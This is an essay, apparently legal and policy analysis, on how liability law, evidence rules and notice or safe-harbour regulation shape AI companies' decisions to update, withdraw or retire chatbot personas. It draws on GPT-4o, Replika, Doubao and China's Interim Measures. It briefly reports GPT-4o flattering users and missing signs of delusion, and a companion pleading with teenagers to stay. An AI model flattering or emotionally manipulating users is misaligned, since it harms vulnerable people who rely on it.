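Economists have tested whether liability discourages companies from improving their products, mostly with data on manufacturers. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American firms in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability increased the intensity of their research and development by 15 per cent. Very high liability costs had the opposite effect. The link was stronger for research into products than into production methods, which fits the growing importance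 of lawsuits over defective designs at the time. But firms with adventurous products may simply have had both larger research budgets and higher insurance premiums.

Liability did more damage when it fell on companies that earned little from the risky product. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied what happened after Vitek, a leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990. Injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Suppliers of polymers and silicone then began withdrawing from the whole market for medical implants.

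Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers abroad, so weak demand for implants is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

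A language model developer that sells access to a small companion app is in a similar position to DuPont. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw where harms are hard to predict and many customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and they name artificial intelligence as a field where this could happen. A developer worried about injury claims could stop serving companion apps, which would quickly remove all their harmless personas as well as the harmful ones.

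A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), comes closer to measuring delay. It followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and matched their applications to sell new devices with mass lawsuits comprising more than 215,000 individual cases. In a year without active litigation, a firm had about a 37 per cent chance of applying to sell a new device in the product categories that attracted these lawsuits. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Applications from other firms selling the same kind of device fell about half as much, and the defendants' applications in other categories did not fall.

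Firms that get sued may differ from those that do not, so Galasso and Luo also used two features of American regulation that changed the likelihood of a lawsuit:

- From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report problems to a database that the public could not see. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but additional hidden reports did not.
- In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court exempted devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many claims under state law. Lawsuits over those devices then became less common than lawsuits over other high-risk devices.

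Both comparisons confirmed that litigation reduced the number of new products.

Applications fell soon after a lawsuit began, stayed low however long it lasted, and recovered only after it ended. This timing suggests that the firms weren't just taking time to design something safer. Galasso and Luo think the firms may have waited because they feared that plaintiffs would use a redesigned product as evidence against the old one. People in the industry confirmed to them that this was a worry.

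Meanwhile, the firms filed more patents during litigation, and a larger share of those patents concerned safety. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during and after the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo could not calculate the risk per patient, because they did not know how often doctors used each device. Still, the lawsuits seem to have encouraged firms to invent safer products, but also to have given them a reason to delay selling those products.

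An AI provider would probably not wait that long. It can retrain a persona without applying to a regulator, and if it keeps a dangerous one running, injuries and claims accumulate every month. The finding about public reports is more worrying for AI. OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency. If such information attracts lawsuits, providers have a reason to publish less of it or to avoid measuring the problem.

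### Using a repair as evidence

American courts have long tried to remove the fear that a repair will be treated as an admission of fault. Sheppard (2022), in *Subsequent Remedial Contractual Measures*, traces the idea to an English judge who in 1869 rejected the inference that, because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", people were foolish before. The modern federal version is *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it as evidence of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They can use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

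Alice Carrier, whose mother is suing OpenAI, died on 2 July 2025. In a federal court, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would prevent her mother from using ChatGPT's retraining that October to prove that the product was defective. It would not exclude the April 2025 rollback, because the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm, as the committee that drafted it explained in 1997.

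But her case is in a California state court, where OpenAI has less protection. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in a vehicle that plunged 500 feet into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gear box. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer started making the gear box from malleable iron. The jury heard about the change and awarded Ault $700,000. The manufacturer appealed, but the court held that California's equivalent of Rule 407 does not apply to strict liability claims. The court found it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to keep one change out of evidence.

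Justice Clark dissented, pointing out that car makers change hundreds of things in each new model for reasons unrelated to safety. A jury that hears about only one of them may give it too much weight. His objection applies well to ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates constantly. Most American courts now exclude later design changes in strict liability cases, but California still follows *Ault*. The device study also casts doubt on the majority's confidence. Firms in the study held back new products even though the lawsuits were in federal courts, where Rule 407 has expressly covered product defects since 1997.

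In the coordinated San Francisco cases, plaintiffs can probably use OpenAI's later safety updates to support their strict liability claims but not to prove negligence. The judge may have to tell jurors to consider the updates only for the strict liability claims.

Suppose the invented provider's persona has already injured 50 people, causing $250 million in losses, and that evidence of an urgent change would raise the provider's share from 20 to 25 per cent. Acting now would then cost it another $12.5 million, which would extend the delay by another month and a quarter. The provider could also try to avoid the problem by describing a safety change as an ordinary upgrade, which would leave users less informed about the danger.

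The rule does not always protect the tests behind an update either. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not exclude a stress test done after a crash, because the test was separate from any repair that followed. A provider whose tests show that the current persona responds badly to suicidal users may therefore have to defend those results in court, even if the judge excludes evidence of the new model.

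Rule 407 does not help a provider whose users sue over the safety update itself. The update comes before the alleged harm, and the users could not explain their claim without it. This follows from the rule's wording and the committee's note, but no court appears to have decided the point for a chatbot.

The rule might cover what the provider does afterwards. If a Replika subscriber had sued in federal court over the changes of February 2023, Luka could have argued that its restoration of the old companions in March was a later remedy, so the subscriber could not use it to prove that the removal was wrongful. The argument would be less certain in a contract claim. Sheppard explains that most of the federal appeals courts to consider the question apply the rule to contracts, while a minority think its language about injuries and negligence does not fit them. A provider that reworded its terms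 after a dispute to make clear that it can retire a persona would face the same disagreement. Without protection, companies have a reason not to clarify their terms or restore users' old companions.

### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

There is little public evidence of how AI companies weigh these legal risks when they schedule updates. OpenAI told investors in a financing document, seen by CNBC and described by Fahrutdinov, that lawsuits were among the main threats to its business. According to Newsfilter, the company counted at least 14 suits by ChatGPT users or their families, who blamed it for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". But companies routinely list such risks for investors, and the disclosure does not show whether the suits hastened or delayed any update.

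The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 is more informative, because OpenAI reversed a decision that had upset its users. The known facts suggest that it did so to keep customers rather than to avoid lawsuits. If it had feared lawsuits, one might expect some sign of a legal threat before the reversal. The day after OpenAI began removing the model, Altman said it would return. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users had announced they were cancelling their subscriptions, and that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of the model's traits. OpenAI also raised paying subscribers' usage limits, which a Gizmodo article quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* called "a clear peace offering". Higher limits are a sensible way to keep customers, but they would not settle a legal claim over the missing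 model.

OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o only for paying users could reflect either a commercial motive or concern about liability, because paying users also had better legal claims than free users.

OpenAI already knew that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion, so the risk of injury claims was a reason not to bring it back. The Raine family filed the first wrongful death suit two weeks after every paying user had regained access, so the suit cannot explain the return. OpenAI kept the model for more than five months after the suit, though it routed sensitive conversations to other models. Customer pressure therefore prolonged the use of a persona with known weaknesses, and liability law apparently did not contribute to this.

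Customer demand can also explain why OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, since the company cited low use. The injury suits had multiplied by then and may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI did not mention them. Protest alone did not bring the model back. #Keep4o Community counts more than a million posts by the movement, which was still asking for the model's return in May. OpenAI may have expected to lose few subscribers.

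Other safety changes happened quickly for different reasons. The fault in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was obvious, and Replika faced a regulator's deadline. Since the Raine suit, OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT and added safeguards, whereas the device makers seem to have frozen their products. The suits may have encouraged this work, but OpenAI had started addressing users' distress before the first suit, and regulators and journalists were also pressing it to act.

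### Liability as a reason to test earlier

Supporters of liability can answer that fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful before they change anything. In suits filed in October 2026, eight states accuse OpenAI of moving from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing, according to Bernard and Hendrix's summary. A company that has to pay for rushed releases has a reason to slow them down without delaying repairs.

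The same logic applies to users who lose a persona. Suppose the invented provider could spend $2 million testing its new persona with a small group of long-standing users. Their reactions would help it improve the change, so that it upset only 20,000 people instead of 50,000. If each upset user gets a $20 refund, the trial saves the provider $600,000 and is not worth running. If each can recover $500, the trial saves $15 million and the provider runs it. That is the right decision if each user's distress is worth $500.

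The result depends on when the trial takes place. If the provider starts a half-month trial only after discovering the injuries, five more people are seriously injured during it. The provider pays $5 million of their $25 million loss, which raises its own cost for the trial to $7 million, so it still goes ahead. But the full cost of the trial, including the victims' share, is $27 million, while the distress it prevents amounts to $15 million. If the provider had tested a replacement before the danger appeared, the trial would have cost only $2 million.

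Higher liability does not always lead to more preparation. Galasso and Luo describe a theoretical model by Chen and Hua in which firms can make a product safer before selling it or fix faults afterwards. Higher liability strengthens the incentives to do both, but it also brings those incentives into conflict, and over some range it makes firms invest less before the sale. An AI provider may be particularly tempted to launch first and repair later, because repairs reach every user within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, and repaired it afterwards.

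Courts may also make a provider too cautious about replacing a persona. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If judges treated personas the same way, a provider could expect more blame for an unfamiliar fault in a safer new model than for a familiar fault in the old one. That would give the provider a legal reason to keep the less safe model.

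The case for liability is stronger for planned changes than for emergencies, because delaying a planned change does not hold up an urgent repair. Before removing GPT-4o in August 2025, for example, OpenAI could have asked the model's regular users to try GPT-5 for a few weeks.

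## Notice, transition and safe-harbour rules

Under a fourth view, providers may change any persona, but the law regulates how they do it. Warning users, giving them copies of their data and returning unspent money costs a provider far less than paying damages for grief, so these duties give it less reason to delay a repair than liability for grief would. China has put part of this approach into law through its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, as the providers of three large chatbots were withdrawing companions that users had made.

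### China's Interim Measures

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, except customer service bots, study tools and work assistants that do not provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them as unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, so ChatGPT's users in China probably gain nothing from them. The table draws on a law firm's complete Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

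| Article | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Providers may not indulge users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships | Where comfort becomes dependence |
| 10 | Providers must keep the service safe through launch, upgrades and closure, and may not aim to replace social contact | How to protect users from the upgrade or closure itself |
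| 16 | Users can copy and delete chat records and other past interaction data | File format, time limit after closure, moving a character elsewhere |
| 18 | Providers must warn users who show signs of over-dependence, and remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use | What to do if warnings fail |
| 20 | Providers must tell users in advance before they stop a service, or announce it promptly if they cannot | Minimum period, reasons, personal messages |
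| 21 | Providers must run a channel for appeals and complaints, with a stated procedure and deadlines | Any right to have a persona restored |
| 22 | Providers must assess safety when new technology significantly changes the service | Harm from losing the old version |
| 24 | Providers that find a major safety risk must restrict or stop the service and keep records | Reporting the risk to users |

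Article 20 is narrower than the draft that China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published for comment in December, which also applied when a provider took a feature offline. The final text applies when a provider stops the service, which Latham & Watkins takes to mean ending it entirely. ByteDance could therefore argue that it owed Doubao's users no notice because the chatbot kept running. A user could reply that the agents, not the ordinary chatbot, were the human-like service. A provider that retrains a companion to be colder has not stopped the service under either reading. It may have to send the provincial regulator a safety assessment, but Article 20 does not require it to warn users.

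The draft Measures let users delete their chat records, and the final version also lets them make copies. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* is therefore wrong to say that the Measures give people no right to take their data with them, though it is right that neither Doubao nor Qianwen let users take a character to another company's app.

The penalties are weak for a service as large as Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in May. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only to violations that harm someone's life or health. For other serious violations, the authorities can fine a provider up to 100,000 yuan and order it to stop the service, but that order has little effect on a company that has just closed the service without notice.

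The Measures do not say when users can claim compensation, so users would have to rely on China's general civil law. 法治日报's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), by the legal scholar Cui Jingzi, argues that a provider may be in breach of contract if it wrongly interrupts a service or deletes memories it agreed to keep. Damages for emotional harm would require an infringement of personal rights and serious mental suffering. These are Cui's proposals for applying the law, and the article cites no judgment that adopts them.

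### What the withdrawals showed

*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao announced its closure on the evening of 3 July and Qianwen the next morning. Doubao's users therefore had 12 days' notice, and people who had made agents on Qianwen had six, although the Measures had been public for almost three months. The companies may not have decided until July. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that developers did not know how to comply because the authorities had not published detailed standards.

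Qianwen users who updated the app could export their conversations and view their agents' settings until the shutdown (王, 2026, *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能*), so The Next Web is wrong that Qianwen gave them nothing. But they had very little time, and their agents closed five days before the right to copy data took effect. If Alibaba still held the records on 15 July, a user could argue that Article 16 entitled them to a copy.

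Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. Lv reports that both companies blamed uncertainty about the rules. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought they were also cutting spending on a business with poor commercial prospects. These reasons could all be true. Article 20 does not require companies to give a reason, so users have no official account to check.

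### American companion laws

The main American state laws on AI companions contain no similar duties about notice of a change, copies of chats or the end of a service, at least as Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes them. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, to have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to remind known minors to take a break every three hours. New York's law also concentrates on suicide and disclosure. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect on 1 January 2027, deal with suicide, sexual exploitation and the manipulation of minors.

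SB 243 lets people sue if a violation of the law injures them, but the loss of a persona would not itself be a violation. These laws are more likely to cause persona changes than to soften their effect on users. For example, a provider whose companion pleads with teenagers to stay may have to retrain it before January.

### What each safeguard can do

Advance notice gives users time to save their chats, finish their work, cancel a subscription and find other support. The FTC complainant who expected to spend 250 hours adapting to a new model would need about nine weeks at four hours a day. The provider pays to run the old version during the notice period. Notice doesn't help people who never see it, which is one reason Article 19 of the EU directive requires a message that the consumer can keep.

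An explanation is easy to write, helps users decide whether to stay, and gives regulators a statement they can later compare with internal documents. Doubao's notice shows how easily a company could satisfy a rule that only required an explanation. A more useful rule would require the provider to say what is changing, why, and whether it considered keeping the old version. The provider could leave out details that would help people get around a new filter.

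Exports protect a user's record of the relationship, and sometimes the means to rebuild it. One student says she and her Doubao boyfriend exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Saving that many by screenshot is impractical, so an export rule should require a complete, searchable file. It should also cover the character's settings, because a description of how a companion speaks may be more useful on another platform than the transcripts. Even with those settings, a different model may never sound right. An export also puts intimate conversations into a file that someone else could steal or read.

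Refunds only return money, so they would not have helped people who used Doubao's agents for free, and they are least reliable when a company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with about 12 million monthly users and losses of $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), which cites Reuters. Subscriptions kept renewing while the company looked for a buyer. American bankruptcy law ranks consumers' prepayments, up to a few thousand dollars per person, above ordinary debts but below secured lenders' claims. A company that sells annual or lifetime plans could put part of the money in a protected account.

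The same bankruptcy shows that a promise of legacy access depends on the finances of the company that makes it. Disney planned to bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but that sum would cover less than three months of Character.AI's losses. Character.AI said that users could still export their data if it closed, but it did not promise that their characters would survive.

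For a solvent company, legacy access is the safeguard closest to what attached users want. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, an option to return to the original companion reduced the mourning people expected to feel. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying repeatedly to undo it. OpenAI may have encouraged this in August 2025 by restoring GPT-4o with no end date. Legacy access with a fixed end date would give users time without leaving them to guess whether another protest might work.

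In a staged change, a provider gives the new persona to new customers first, then to existing users who volunteer, and finally to everyone else. The provider can find faults while few people are affected and can still undo the change. Running two versions costs more, and a staged change is too slow for an emergency. A provider could also abuse this method by dividing a large change into many small ones, each too small to require notice. To prevent this, a rule would have to measure the total change over several months.

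A designed farewell, the least familiar of these ideas, aims to give users a sense of closure and turn them towards other people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* bases its four design principles on grief research and self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, so a provider might let each user choose a last day within the notice period. The app could then help them write a summary of what they had shared and suggest people to contact.

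A farewell is easy to provide, but it could do harm if the companion delivers it. Someone who already believes that a company has imprisoned a conscious being might take a tearful goodbye as proof. A goodbye to a teenager might also resemble the simulated-abandonment messages that the new state laws target. The provider should probably deliver the message in its own name and let the companion answer questions plainly. No trial appears to have tested such a farewell on people losing a long-term companion.

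Publishing a model's weights is the only safeguard that a provider can never withdraw, and it would protect users even if the provider went out of business. But anyone could remove the model's filters, and nobody could repair all the copies. Most users could not run a model of GPT-4o's size at home, so they would depend on another company to host it, and that company could change its prompts or shut it down. The weights also might not reproduce the old companion without the memory system and instructions that surrounded them.

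### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Preserving a retired model's weights privately is a compromise that makes it possible to bring the model back later. Anthropic gave several reasons for promising to do this, including that some users value a particular model's character. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, a step meant for the model's possible benefit rather than the users'.

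Preserving a retired model's weights does not give anyone access to it. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it, but has not promised to do the same for every model. In its policy for developers, it has promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

OpenAI sets minimum notice periods for developers but not for ChatGPT's users. It could give users one day's notice and still keep its January 2026 promise to be clear about changes. Anthropic has publicly committed to preserving model weights, but OpenAI has made no comparable public commitment for GPT-4o.

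Lange's design principles help show what is missing. *Commitment calibration* means that a companion should not suggest more permanence than its provider will guarantee, so a provider that promises two weeks' notice should not let its companion promise to stay forever. *Continuity assurance* calls for protection from outside the relationship, because the companion cannot protect the user from its own provider. A published minimum notice period for consumers would be a modest start, and both companies could model it on their existing policies for developers.

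### A two-track rule

A notice period also keeps a dangerous persona running, and the announcement could increase the harm because attached users may spend more time with a companion they are about to lose.

A two-track rule would avoid this. Providers could make a change immediately if they had documented a serious risk, and would have to give ordinary notice of any other change. China's Measures already contain the outline of such a rule. Article 20 requires advance notice where possible, and Article 24 requires providers to act on a major safety risk. The version below is a proposal, and its time limits are illustrative.

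| | Urgent change | Ordinary change |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Written evidence, dated before the change, of a serious risk to life, health or children | Any other reason, including cost, low use or a simpler menu |
| Timing | At once | 60 days after a personal message |
| Explanation | Within three days | In that message |
| Chats and settings | Export for 90 days afterwards | Export during the notice period and for 90 days afterwards |
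| Prepaid money | Refund of the unused part | Refund of the unused part |
| Old version | Withdrawn; review within 30 days for a narrower fix | Available until the announced date |
| Support | Crisis contacts and trained staff | Optional farewell |

The rule should apply only to changes that an ordinary user would notice and mind. Otherwise, providers would have to announce every minor correction. Companion apps should meet the rule in full. A general chatbot might qualify for a shorter period unless it offers the persona as a named option, as ChatGPT did with GPT-4o.

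A provider can often block or reroute dangerous conversations immediately and keep the rest of the persona running through the notice period. OpenAI did something like this when it routed sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. This doesn't work if the persona as a whole is the danger, as it may be when months of agreement have strengthened someone's delusion.

The April 2025 rollback would have qualified as urgent. The removal of GPT-4o that August and its retirement in February 2026 would both have required ordinary notice, and 15 days' notice would have been too short. Luka could have used the urgent track in February 2023 to keep children away from sexual content, but it would have needed separate evidence of danger to remove that content for adults outside Italy without warning. Doubao and Qianwen would have had to start the 60-day notice period by mid-May to close their agents on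 15 July, which would have been possible only if the authorities had published their detailed standards earlier.

### Checking a claim of danger

A regulator would have to check urgent changes afterwards, because approving each one in advance would cause the delay that the rule is meant to prevent. The provider could file a short record within a week, giving the incidents or test results that prompted the change, the other fixes it considered and the name of the executive who approved the change. China's draft would have required providers to report to the authorities when they restricted or stopped service because of a major safety hazard involving a user. Article 24 now requires them only to keep records, though provincial regulators review safety assessments each year.

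An outside reviewer with access to those records would also be one way to achieve Lange's third principle, *structural separation*, which would partly separate the companion from the provider's power to revise it. The reviewer would need the technical skill to rerun the tests, and the provider should not be able to choose the most lenient reviewer. Cui suggests that test reports, interaction logs and records from official investigations could also serve as evidence in users' civil cases. That would help users who cannot see how the service works, although logs of other people's conversations would need strict protection.

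Without checks, providers would be tempted to cite safety as an excuse to avoid running an old model for 60 days. A reviewer should be suspicious if the provider still sells the supposedly dangerous version to businesses, or if its employees wrote at length about costs but hardly mentioned injuries in internal messages. Continued sale to businesses does not by itself prove a pretext, because a model that is risky as a teenager's companion may be safe inside a company's accounting software.

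Injury lawsuits also discourage providers from falsely claiming that a persona is dangerous, because a provider that records such a danger creates evidence for anyone the persona has already hurt. This discourages honest records too. A legislature could keep the record out of injury trials, but then victims would lose important evidence and providers would risk less by making a false claim. It seems better to leave the record available to victims, and to let providers rely on the urgent track only if they have written one.

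### Existing shields and proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour could protect a provider from claims over a lost persona if the provider followed the correct procedure. It should not cover injuries caused by the old persona or the new one. On its own, it would change little, because American providers already face almost no liability for the loss of a persona. It would become useful if a legislature also created an enforceable duty to give notice, since providers would then want to know exactly when they may change a persona without notice.

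The closest existing safe harbour is section 230(c)(2) of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that act in good faith to restrict access to material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, the appeals court said that this protection can apply even to a company that helped to create the material. Luka could have invoked it for a filter on erotic messages. It applies less clearly when a provider retrains a model's tone or retires the model altogether, because the provider is replacing a product and not just blocking material. No court appears to have decided whether the protection covers either kind of change to a chatbot.

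The good-faith requirement in Section 230(c)(2) offers some protection against pretexts. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a security company could not claim immunity if it had blocked a competitor's programs to win business. But a provider can qualify for immunity without warning users, explaining its decision or returning their data.

Newer safe harbours come with conditions, though none was written for changes to an AI's personality. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical documentation and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The bill would not cover ordinary customers of a companion app, but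 its 30-day deadline could be adapted for explaining an urgent personality change.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that independent organisations certify AI models. As introduced, it would have given certified developers a defence in some injury cases. Such organisations could also review claims of danger, but their independence would be doubtful if developers paid them and could switch to a more lenient one. A defence against injury claims would also be the wrong reward here, because it would reduce the pressure on developers to fix a harmful persona.

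The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes a defence for companies that discover a violation through their own testing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence does not block private lawsuits. A similar rule for personas could protect a provider that finds a danger in its own tests and acts on it within days. It should cover only the decision not to give users notice, so that a company that finds a danger but leaves the persona running gets no protection.
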